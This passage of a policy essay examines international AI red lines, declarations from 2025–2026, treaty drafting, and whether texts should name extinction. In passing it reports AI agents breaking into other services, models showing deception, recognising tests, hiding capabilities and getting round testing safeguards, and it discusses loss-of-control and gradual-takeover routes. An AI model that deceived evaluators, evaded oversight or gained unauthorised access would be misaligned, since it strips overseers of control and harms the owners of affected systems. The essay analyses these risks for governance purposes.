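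The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) gives the opposite impression. Its priorities include reducing digital divides, making AI sustainable and avoiding market concentration. In the paragraph on trust and safety, participants noted the voluntary commitments from earlier summits and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", but nothing there restricts self-improvement or requires a means of shutdown. Given what delegates heard about science fiction, disbelief is the more likely explanation, at least for the hosts. Some of the other signatories had signed the Bletchley declaration 15 months earlier, so they may have been following the hosts' lead.

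Earlier drafts can be better evidence of why a policy text leaves extinction out than the final version. The EU expert group's drafts, for example, record that many members considered superintelligence unrealistic, which a reader could not have inferred from the omission alone.

Since July 2026, shutdown clauses have been a less reliable clue that a text's drafters worry about extinction, because an official who worries only about cyberattacks now also has a reason to want an off switch. A limit on self-improvement is still better evidence of that worry, but its absence proves little. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction, yet in November 2026 their companies signed a declaration that mentions neither extinction nor self-improvement.

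### Three statements from autumn 2026

Volker Türk used much stronger language when he opened a session of the UN Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026. Türk (2026), in *HRC 63*, said he shared the concerns of industry insiders that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". A few sentences later, he asked the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to come together around "agreed red lines". Most of the speech was about wars, discrimination and repression. He did not specify any red lines, but his two examples of AI that is "too powerful", described earlier, both involve systems evading human control.

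The leaders' appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), was published two weeks later. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed it, along with the president of the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States or China. The leaders write that AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control", and warn that development could outpace people's ability to manage its risks. They ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and governments for shared reporting of serious incidents.

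The leaders also want UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This is a weak tripwire, since crossing a threshold would only lead to a meeting. The leaders did not specify which capabilities would count or what states should do once they met.

On 9 November, Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris call. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text, which has three main commitments:

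- Policymakers, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models. It will pay particular attention to misuse in cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and to risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, "including loss of control".
- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They will also install ways to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use.
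- Signatories will share information about serious incidents, including failures of control and precursor signals of serious harm. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

The coverage of training and internal use goes well beyond ordinary product safety. But a shutdown mechanism that works only on operations within the developer's control would not stop a model that had copied itself to someone else's servers. The declaration also contains no red lines or thresholds, including any level of risk at which a developer must use the mechanism. Its strongest terms for the scale of harm are "large-scale damages" and "cascading systemic risks".

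Published versions of the declaration list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society bodies. The Dutch version adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The three added governments probably signed later, since the declaration stayed open to new signatories and all three had taken part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) ("Macron brings together governments and technology companies").

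The wording also differs. The Canadian copy calls for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy and the host's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add verification.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak to be effective, and that the declaration set no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary took part in the meeting. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that it is not yet clear how the commitments will be enforced.

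| Text | Who signed or spoke | Red line or threshold? | Loss of control? | Extinction or existential risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | Over 300 prominent people and 90 organisations | Red lines, none specified in the call itself | Yes, as growing difficulty in exerting "meaningful human control" | No |
| Speech by Türk, 7 September 2026 | One UN official | Red lines, none specified | Yes, through examples | Yes, existential risk |
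| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | Leaders and ministers of 20 countries, and the president of the European Commission | Capability thresholds, none specified | Only indirectly, by insisting on human control | No |
| Paris call, 9 November 2026 | Six to nine governments and nine or ten companies, depending on the list, plus civil society bodies | Neither | Yes, by name | No |

### What had changed by September 2026

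When the Global Call appeared in 2025, most evidence about loss of control came from laboratory tests. In February 2026, Yoshua Bengio said in Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", as frontier models began to show early signs of deception and of recognising when they were being tested. The July break-ins followed. Katanich, in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*, thinks Türk's remark about systems escaping their test environments referred partly to the break-ins.

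France changed its position particularly quickly. On 23 September 2026, under the French presidency, the UN Security Council heard from Altman and Amodei. Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* ("Emmanuel Macron puts AI on a par with nuclear power and space") reports that the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, warned the Council about unanticipated capabilities in frontier models. Campaigners had helped to change France's position. When a reader of *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform*, Segerie's running series of posts, congratulated him on France's new attitude, Segerie called it a team effort that went beyond CeSIA.

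In an interview around the time of the November meeting, Macron himself divided the dangers of AI into those to children, to democratic security and to national security, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) ("Emmanuel Macron calls for a ban on AI that poses a risk to children"). His three categories did not include extinction, and the ban he wanted was on uses of AI that put children at risk.

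The new evidence helps to explain why official texts now mention loss of control, but not why only Türk spoke of existential risk. The leaders who signed the Call for Control, published two weeks after his speech, had as much evidence as he did. They cited the same kind of event, writing that AI systems had got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. But agents had already broken into other people's computers, whereas extinction remained a forecast that every signatory would have had to endorse.

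A coalition can easily fail to agree on a word that nearly all its members would accept. Suppose 20 governments each have a 95% chance of accepting a contested word, and decide independently. The chance that all of them accept it is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. Drafters who want every signature are therefore safer deleting the word, even though on average 19 of the 20 governments would accept it. Real governments influence one another, so a few strong supporters could raise the chance of agreement, and one determined opponent could greatly reduce it.

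Türk did not need anyone else's agreement to speak, and he did not have to draft or enforce the rule. His job includes criticising governments, and he had already criticised several of the most powerful by name that morning. He was still fairly careful, saying that AI "could" pose an existential risk and attributing the concern to people in the industry. His speech did not bind any government, and the two declarations that governments signed that autumn used neither "existential risk" nor "red lines".

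## Whether red lines help when extinction is not named

Segerie defends the campaign's wording on causal as well as tactical grounds. If most of the worst outcomes would happen only after people lost control of AI, governments that forbid the steps towards losing control also guard against extinction, whatever reason they give. This argument works only if every likely route to extinction involves something the red lines forbid. It also assumes that the stated reason for a line does not affect how strict the line is, how courts read it or how seriously people take the danger.

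### Five routes and ten example lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives ten examples of red lines. Six restrict uses: nuclear launch decisions, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, impersonation, harm to children, and the manipulation of large populations by systems more persuasive than human experts. The other four concern cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, unauthorised self-replication or self-improvement, and systems that people cannot shut down.

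*Extinction of the human species* describes three ways AI could lead to a global catastrophe: more powerful warfare, faster progress in dangerous sciences such as biology, and loss of control over a system more capable than people. The table divides these into four routes and adds a fifth, slower one. The table is based on the generous assumption that every government adopts all ten lines and every developer obeys them.

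| Route | Example lines that bear on it | Would they stop it? | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Weapons of mass destruction | Mostly | Misuse of a model that its developer keeps for internal research |
| Escaped AI that copies itself | Self-replication, shutdown, cyberattacks | Yes, if tests find the ability in time | A model that hides what it can do |
| Runaway self-improvement | Self-improvement, shutdown | Only if nobody authorises it | Self-improvement with the developer's permission |
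| Nuclear war triggered by AI | Nuclear command, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons | Partly | A false warning that a human leader believes |
| Gradual displacement of people from decisions | Manipulation, surveillance, nuclear command, autonomous weapons | No | Nearly all of it |

The lines work best against an AI system that escapes and copies itself. Three of them overlap, so another might still catch a developer that misjudged one. They are less complete against an agent that attacks other computers while its weights stay where they are. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that the OpenAI system that broke into Hugging Face also accessed four other publicly available services, which an agent can do without copying itself.

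The campaign needs a separate line on weapons of mass destruction because a terrorist could use a fully obedient model to cause a pandemic. So loss of control does not precede every harm on the campaign's own list.

The line on nuclear command has the same gap as the principle the United States and China agreed on. If a warning system reports a satellite fault as an attack, and a president believes the report and orders a strike, a war starts without anyone crossing the line, because a human made the decision. A stricter line would also cover the systems that give leaders information.

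Gradual displacement is the hardest route to block because it involves no obvious act to forbid. A bank might let AI approve loans, a ministry might let it draft the budget, and an army might let it plan supplies. Each step saves money, someone authorises it, and competitors that refuse fall behind. After 20 years, there may be nobody left who can do these jobs without AI. If most tax revenue then comes from automated businesses rather than wages, governments also have less reason to listen to citizens. People could still switch off any single system, as the campaign's line on shutdown requires, but switching off all of them would stop deliveries of food and electricity.

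One reader of the call's announcement imagined AI systems taking over AI research while prosperity and human figureheads kept everyone content. People might notice only later that they had lost their say in the future and could not get it back. This loss of human power could happen with or without extinction.

The campaign's red lines on surveillance and manipulation could indirectly reduce extinction risk a little, though it would be hard to say by how much. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. For example, a society whose citizens cannot trust what they read may respond badly to a pandemic.

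### The missing line on superintelligence

None of the ten examples in the Global Call forbids building a superintelligence. When the organisers announced the call, a reader argued that such a ban would be the most important red line, because bans on particular acts might not restrain a system that surpasses people as much as people surpass animals. Segerie replied that the red line on self-improvement covers a precursor to superintelligence.

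That answer is weaker than it sounds, because the example covers only systems that can improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". The condition makes sense for self-replication, but the companies most eager to automate AI research would authorise self-improvement. A company could let its models design their successors for years without crossing the red line, as long as a manager approved each one.

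The same reader raised this problem in reply to Segerie. Someone who approves an AI system's decisions without reviewing them might not slow it down much, and a limit on how autonomous research may become might delay superintelligence without preventing it. The reader suggested limiting what AI agents can do in long real-world tasks, such as running a small business. This limit would apply however the developer produced the ability, including through more computing power and ordinary human research, which the red line on self-improvement does not cover.

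A better defence of the campaign's list is that it forbids developing any system "capable of" replicating itself without permission. A superintelligence could surely do that, and could probably prevent people from shutting it down, which another line on the list covers. Read literally, the two lines together forbid building a superintelligence without mentioning it. But a literal reading might also forbid existing models, since some experts say that current models can replicate. Governments would then be tempted to interpret the lines more loosely, which might allow superintelligence after all.

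Segerie later listed stricter options. One, which he credited to a letter from the Vatican, would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. If the aim is to prevent superintelligence, a line that names it is more reliable than one that relies on a precursor.

### How much a limit may cost

Even if two groups of drafters forbid the same act, they may disagree about how strict the limit should be. Suppose a limit on AI delays new medicines and other benefits, and that the total loss is equivalent to 10,000 lives. Lawmakers who weigh costs against benefits should accept the limit if:

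reduction in the probability of disaster × number of deaths in the disaster > 10,000

If the disaster would kill a million people, the limit has to reduce its probability by more than 10,000 / 1,000,000, or one percentage point. If it would kill all eight billion people alive, the limit has to reduce its probability by more than 10,000 / 8,000,000,000, or about 1.25 in a million. The required reduction is 8,000 times smaller, although the limit and its drawbacks are the same. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how people discuss risk in public, expresses the principle that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it needs to be to deserve attention.

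| Cost of the limit, in lives | Reduction needed if a million people would die | Reduction needed if everyone would die |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 percentage points | About 1 in 80 million |
| 10,000 | 1 percentage point | About 1.25 in a million |
| 1 million | 100 percentage points | About 1.25 in 10,000 |
| 100 million | Impossible | 1.25 percentage points |

The stated reason therefore matters much more for limits that sacrifice large benefits than for limits that sacrifice little. A ban on unauthorised self-replication gives up very little, so a drafter who has never thought about extinction could still support it. A halt to frontier AI lasting decades might delay cures that would have saved millions of people. Such a halt would be very hard to justify by the risk of a disaster that kills a million people, but fairly easy to justify if it modestly reduced the risk of extinction.

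The same reasoning affects how cautiously to apply a measured threshold. When a test gives a wide range of estimates, as METR's did for Claude Opus 4.6, someone who mainly fears fraud might apply the limit to the best estimate, while someone who fears extinction has good reason to apply it to the top of the range.

A common objection is that nobody can measure probabilities this small well enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion, and the calculation depends on the difference. A limit might also increase the risk of extinction, for example by driving AI development into secret military projects. If that added two in a million to the risk, it would outweigh the benefit in the example.

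In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger without a weapon asks for someone's wallet and promises an astronomically large reward tomorrow. The promise is almost certainly a lie, but if the stranger names a large enough reward, the expected value of handing over the wallet is still positive. Most people think something is wrong with this reasoning. A regulator who accepted it could justify nearly any restriction by mentioning extinction.

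The objection has less force if the overall risk is not tiny. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Suppose the true risk is only 1%, and a limit removes a thousandth of it. The reduction is then 10 in a million, eight times what the example requires. These figures are still guesses, and the share of the risk that any one rule removes is as hard to measure as the risk itself. But the survey gives some reason to think the overall risk is not as small as the probability in the mugging.

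Others reject the calculation because they think red lines should not be weighed against benefits. Most people who oppose torture did not first estimate how many lives it might save. Someone may likewise believe that we owe it to each person never to let a machine decide to kill them, and that belief does not get stronger if eight billion lives are at stake. Such a rule loses nothing by leaving out extinction, because it was never based on the number of deaths.

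This is convincing for autonomous weapons and social scoring, but it cannot determine a capability threshold. Training a model on a particular amount of computing power is not wrong in itself, so whoever chooses the amount has to weigh what might happen above it against what people give up by staying below it. Drafters can choose the threshold once and then treat it as fixed, but when choosing it they need to know whether they are trying to prevent a million deaths or human extinction.

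### How courts would read the line

The stated reason can also matter years later, when someone disputes what a line means. Under Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's terms, in their context and in light of the treaty's "object and purpose". The context expressly includes the preamble. China has joined the convention. The United States has not ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

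A preamble can change the outcome of a case. In 1998 the appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had to decide whether sea turtles were "exhaustible natural resources" under a 1947 trade agreement. The countries that had brought the case argued that the phrase meant finite resources such as minerals. The judges pointed to the preamble of the WTO's founding agreement, which mentions sustainable development, and ruled that turtles counted.

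A treaty on AI might forbid self-improvement "without explicit human authorization". Suppose a company's models write a plan for training their successor, and a manager approves all 400 pages within a minute. If the treaty's preamble states that uncontrolled self-improvement could lead to human extinction, a court has good grounds to decide that authorisation requires someone to understand the plan. The manager's signature might be enough if the preamble mentions only innovation and consumer protection.

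A preamble that named loss of control would probably lead to the same ruling, because a rubber stamp defeats that purpose too. The campaign's wording therefore makes little difference in a case like this. Naming extinction would matter more in disputes about degree. For example, a government might argue that a model complies with the line on shutdown if it resists in only one test out of 10,000. That failure rate could be tolerable if the worst result were a damaged power grid, but not if it were human extinction.

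A preamble is less useful for interpreting a treaty when it mentions several purposes. In its 2014 ruling on Japanese whaling, the International Court of Justice interpreted a convention whose preamble mentions both conserving whales and developing the whaling industry. The court decided that this justified neither a narrow nor a broad reading of the exception for scientific research, and ruled against Japan on other grounds. An AI treaty would probably have a similar preamble, since in most policy texts praise for the technology comes before the restrictions. The Global Call itself opens with AI's "immense potential to advance human wellbeing".

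Governments could also record their concern about extinction outside the treaty. Article 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets interpreters consult the history of the negotiations if the text remains unclear. But if drafters remove the word "extinction" to win votes, a government that wants a looser reading could cite the deletion as evidence that the others rejected the concern. All of this assumes that a court hears the case, which usually requires the consent of the governments involved.

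### Four texts that name extinction

The best-known statement to name extinction as a risk of AI contains no red line. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which was easy to do because it did not ask anyone to stop anything.

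Governments were still willing to discuss existential risk after the statement. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the subject soon came up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. The British government held its summit at Bletchley Park that November. The statement probably deserves some credit, though ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject. The companies whose leaders had signed it kept building more capable models.

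The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. It mentions extinction in an introductory paragraph, as the last of several concerns that include lost jobs and lost freedoms, but not in the ban itself. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

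That support is evidence against the idea that the word "extinction" keeps prominent people away, though no serving head of government signed the 2025 statement. In March 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent U.S. senator, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, whose opening findings cite the statement and experts' warnings of "catastrophic consequences" as reasons for the legislation. The bill would stop the construction of data centres until Congress passes a law on AI safety. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws against existential risks from AI.

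#### The draft treaty

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for over two decades. Scher and colleagues work there and drafted a treaty to prevent superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until developers can build it safely. It would set two limits on the number of computing operations used to train a model:

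- Above 10^24 operations, training is forbidden.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training.
- Below 10^22, developers are free to proceed.

The upper limit is far stricter than anything in the campaign's list. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so under the limit nobody could train a model on that scale again, though people could keep using existing models. The limits are deliberately low because nobody knows how much computing makes a model dangerous, and setting them too high could be disastrous.

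To enforce the limits, governments would use intelligence agencies, sales records and power consumption data to find existing AI chips. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the upper limit but only 18 days to reach the lower one. The rule would therefore make forbidden training impractical on small private clusters, but it could not by itself ensure that everyone who exceeded the lower limit asked for approval.

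Better algorithms would undermine the limits over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model at the upper limit could, after three years, do what would have taken 27 times as much computing at the start. The draft therefore also restricts research on more capable general AI. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training used only approved methods. They could respond to a violation with diplomacy, sanctions and, if necessary, other ways of disrupting the project.

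The United States and China would lead the agreement, since a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up some benefits of AI, end the American lead and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They think a 10% chance of extinction would justify these sacrifices. They also expect some support from people who worry more about unemployment or misuse, but the arithmetic above suggests that few would accept such large sacrifices for those reasons alone.

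No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for it yet. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Their treaty would cover runaway self-improvement and superintelligence much better than the campaign's examples do. But it would not stop a terrorist from using an existing model or a general from relying on one, so a text that names extinction can still miss some of the ways it could happen.

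#### The Sanders bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, includes the feared outcome in its definition of what it bans. An early summary from Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence to include any system able to carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". By the time they introduced the bill, the sponsors' definition covered systems able to "destroy or disempower humanity", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. A system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in most areas would also count.

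The penalties reflect how serious the sponsors think the danger is. People who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sen. Bernie Sanders' office compares to the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could be forced to dissolve, a penalty described as a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules.

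The bill also forbids precursors to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six listed characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors say that today's models can automate research and hack into computers, so Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the models that leading companies develop now.

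That conclusion seems right, and it shows the drawback of very high stakes. Drafters who want to rule out even a small chance of extinction have a reason to forbid anything that "could" contribute to it. Such a ban is much more burdensome than one aimed at a narrower danger, and it draws opposition from the technology's users more widely.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking personally, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). President Trump had told the UN General Assembly the day before, "We will only encourage superintelligence", though Common Dreams doubts that he knew the word's technical meaning.

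The bill has not become law. In November Casar said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone should be a priority in the new Congress and might even win Republican votes. Casar had openly warned of humanity's destruction, but like Segerie a year earlier, he turned to a precursor when he needed a broader coalition. The narrower bill might not prevent extinction, especially if it keeps the loophole for authorised self-improvement.

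### Whether silence makes the danger look unserious

If hundreds of prominent people list the dangers of AI and leave out extinction, officials may infer that serious people do not believe the risk is real. This could make a stricter line harder to propose later. Signatories can partly prevent this inference by making their own statements. On the campaign's website, for example, the historian Yuval Noah Harari warns that AI could "escape our control" and destroy "the foundations of our humanity".

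CeSIA has collected politicians' statements about AI from nearly 200,000 public documents, covering 19 countries and international organisations. Loss of control, a possible precursor to extinction, is the fourth most discussed risk, and it comes up in both the United States and China. This suggests that loss of control has become a normal political topic, though it does not show what politicians would have said if campaigners had talked more about extinction.

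Critics of existential warnings have the opposite concern, that they distract people from harms AI already causes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs one version of the argument, in which talk of extinction creates hype and investment that draw attention away from those harms. It offers a simpler explanation for the investment, which is that ChatGPT made people excited about AI, and the rush to build more of it then made others worry about extinction.

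In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested for this distraction directly in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people (9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom). Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, except for a control group, which saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely this was within ten years and how much it would matter.

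The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| What people rated | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000 people) | June (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28* | Not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18* | Not reported | +0.12 |
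| Impact of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The existential headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm and did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. The main hint that the headlines distracted people from other harms is the 0.42-point fall in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger June experiment. People thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely, whatever they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

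The experiments are good evidence against a simple form of the distraction argument, but they showed participants only a few headlines on one occasion, which is a weak test of what years of news coverage might do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the experiments leave open whether existential warnings affect institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. Institutions could respond differently from survey participants because a ministry with ten AI specialists has to choose what they work on, while a person can worry about several risks at once.

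*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate the danger to their own lives. Concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, a finding the researchers checked with a test of messages on 1,063 respondents.

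That result supports leaving extinction out of a leaflet, but it is less relevant to a treaty. A campaign has to interest people who have never thought about AI, whereas a treaty has to set rules for developers and judges to follow. Public concern about jobs may also lead to different rules. A government that limits AI to protect employment could restrict customer-service software but leave automated AI research alone.

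Neither experiment can show how governments would respond, because members of the public do not have to defend a text before a parliament, negotiate it with China or pay for enforcement. A better test would give several hundred officials the same draft red line, with a preamble that names extinction for half of them and loss of control for the rest. Researchers could then compare how strict a threshold each group chose, how they interpreted an ambiguous case and whether they would recommend signing.

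*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a similar design with AI experts, who each read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three warned about technology, and the fourth was a WIRED article on AI that did not mention existential risk. Even if the participants were officials, such an experiment would measure their private opinions. A diplomat who personally preferred the stronger preamble might still delete it in a real negotiation on instructions from their government.

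## What a red line should specify

Negotiators can delete more from a red line than its purpose. They can also leave out who has to obey it, how anyone would test for a breach and what happens next. Each omission makes the text easier to sign and harder to use. A usable red line covers nine items:

- Who must comply. The Beijing statement's formula, "no AI system should", addresses software that nobody can fine, so every company can assume that the duty falls on someone else.
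- The forbidden act or capability. If the text names only a feared outcome, such as loss of control, nobody can tell which step towards it is the violation.
- The stage at which the line applies, which may be training, internal use or release. A line that starts at release misses the models that a company keeps for itself.
- The threshold and the test. When these are missing, people start to argue about definitions only after a company has deployed the capability, which is what the forum post *Smokey, This is not ’Nam* says keeps happening.
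- Who judges. If the text appoints no one, the two sides fight over that instead. The blog post *Aligning Anthropic* suggests that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was really about who gets to say what the company's limits are and when someone has crossed them.
- The response and its deadline. Without them, officials have to improvise while the violator carries on.
- The exceptions. A text that lists none may outlaw ordinary work, and companies will then invent exceptions of their own.
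- How people may revise the line. David Manheim, a risk researcher who thinks red lines are worthwhile only with force behind them, tells a joke about a reservoir. Whenever the water gets too low, the managers move the "Do Not Drink Below This Line" sign down another five feet.
- The purpose. Without one, judges have little to guide them in a case that the drafters did not foresee.

### How states get round red lines

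The political scientist Dan Altman studies how governments exploit gaps in each other's red lines. Their usual method is the fait accompli, which *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman, 2018) defines as taking a limited gain without permission, hoping the other side will give way rather than escalate. Altman compares it to a thief who grabs a wallet, without shooting or threatening its owner, and bets that the owner won't attack to get it back. Russia took Crimea this way in 2014.

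*Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) uses data on all land grabs since 1918. States gained territory far more often by fait accompli than by threats, and two-thirds of the land grabs targeted a grey area, such as an unclear border or an island between two countries. The risk of war was often small. Of the 36 island seizures Altman counts since 1918, only the one in the Falklands led to war.

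In Altman's theory, a red line is especially vulnerable if it is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable. AI policy already has examples of all four flaws.

A line is arbitrary if nothing sets it apart from the points on either side. The 2015 nuclear agreement let Iran enrich uranium to 3.67%. After the United States left the agreement, Iran enriched to about 4.5% in 2019, 20% in January 2021 and 60% that April, and none of these steps was an obvious moment for a military response. Anthropic's research threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, has the same flaw, since no important difference separates a doubling from METR's figure of 1.97.

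A red line is imprecise if people can read its words in more than one way. India had promised to use certain Canadian and American nuclear supplies only for peaceful purposes. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device and called this a peaceful nuclear explosion. The dispute over the Fudan experiments was similar, because the researchers counted copying on request as self-replication and their critics did not.

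An incomplete red line leaves open another way to the same goal. In the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, one of Altman's two main case studies, Soviet forces closed the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin without attacking anyone. The Western allies had a written agreement on air corridors but none on land routes, so they flew in supplies, which the Soviet Union could have stopped only by shooting at aircraft. The principle that the United States and China agreed on in 2024 has a similar gap because it does not cover an attack by AI on the computers that command nuclear weapons. National bans often have a different gap. Most of the bans covered in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* restrict how AI is used, so a developer can build a dangerous capability without breaking them.

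A red line that can't be verified encourages secret violations. In Altman's other case study, the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy warned in September 1962 against placing offensive missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union shipped them in secret anyway, and an American spy plane did not photograph the sites until 14 October. A limit on automated research has the same weakness if the evidence stays inside the company, as happened with the forecasts that Anthropic kept out of METR's published review.

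Altman's findings may not extend to everything states care about. An article in War on the Rocks points out that most of the cases involve small islands, rugged and thinly populated land, or covert infiltration of mountains. Governments may have let these gains stand because little was at stake. AI companies are not fighting over territory, but they can have a similar incentive to act first. If a company releases a model that is arguably over the line, millions of people may depend on it by the time an authority reaches a decision. If the company publishes the weights, no authority can reverse the release.

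Altman warns that a clear declared policy "is no panacea" and often favours stationing troops on the disputed ground, as the Western allies did in West Berlin. An attacker then has to fight them or stop. A regulator could get a comparable effect from a licence that expires unless the regulator renews it. If the regulator did nothing, the company would have to stop, so it could no longer gain from delay.

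### A redraft of the line on self-replication

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would prohibit systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This example covers development and deployment, but does not specify who judges, what counts as significant or what authorisation involves. A fuller version might read as follows, with illustrative numbers:

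| Item | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Who must comply | Everyone who develops or runs a general-purpose AI model. Governments answer for those on their territory, including their own armed forces. |
| Forbidden capability | No model may be able to copy itself to a computer that its operator has not assigned to it and start running there. |
| Forbidden act | No developer may adopt changes that AI systems have made to the design, data or training of a general-purpose model unless a named person has examined and approved them. Once AI progress reaches twice its average pace for 2022 to 2025, the developer also needs a licence. |
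| Stage | Both limits cover training, internal use and release. |
| Threshold and test | For replication, testers tell the model to copy itself across a network with ordinary commercial security. They give it no passwords and no prepared copy. It must fail 300 times out of 300. For self-improvement, outside evaluators estimate the pace of progress every six months. |
| Who judges | An independent authority, advised by evaluators whom the developer does not choose. |
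| Response and deadline | The developer disconnects a model that fails the test and informs the authority within 24 hours. The authority rules within 30 days. The model stays offline until the authority permits its return. |
| Exceptions | Copies that the operator orders, and replication tests on sealed networks that the authority has approved. |
| Revision | The authority may tighten a test at once. It may relax one only after publishing its reasons and waiting six months, and never while a case under that test is open. |
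| Purpose | One of the two clauses discussed below. |

The redraft bans the ability to replicate but only a certain way of pursuing self-improvement. Any model that writes good code has some ability to improve AI, so a ban on that ability would catch nearly every useful model. The researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues had difficulty with the definition even in the case of compiler optimisation, a routine way of making software run faster.

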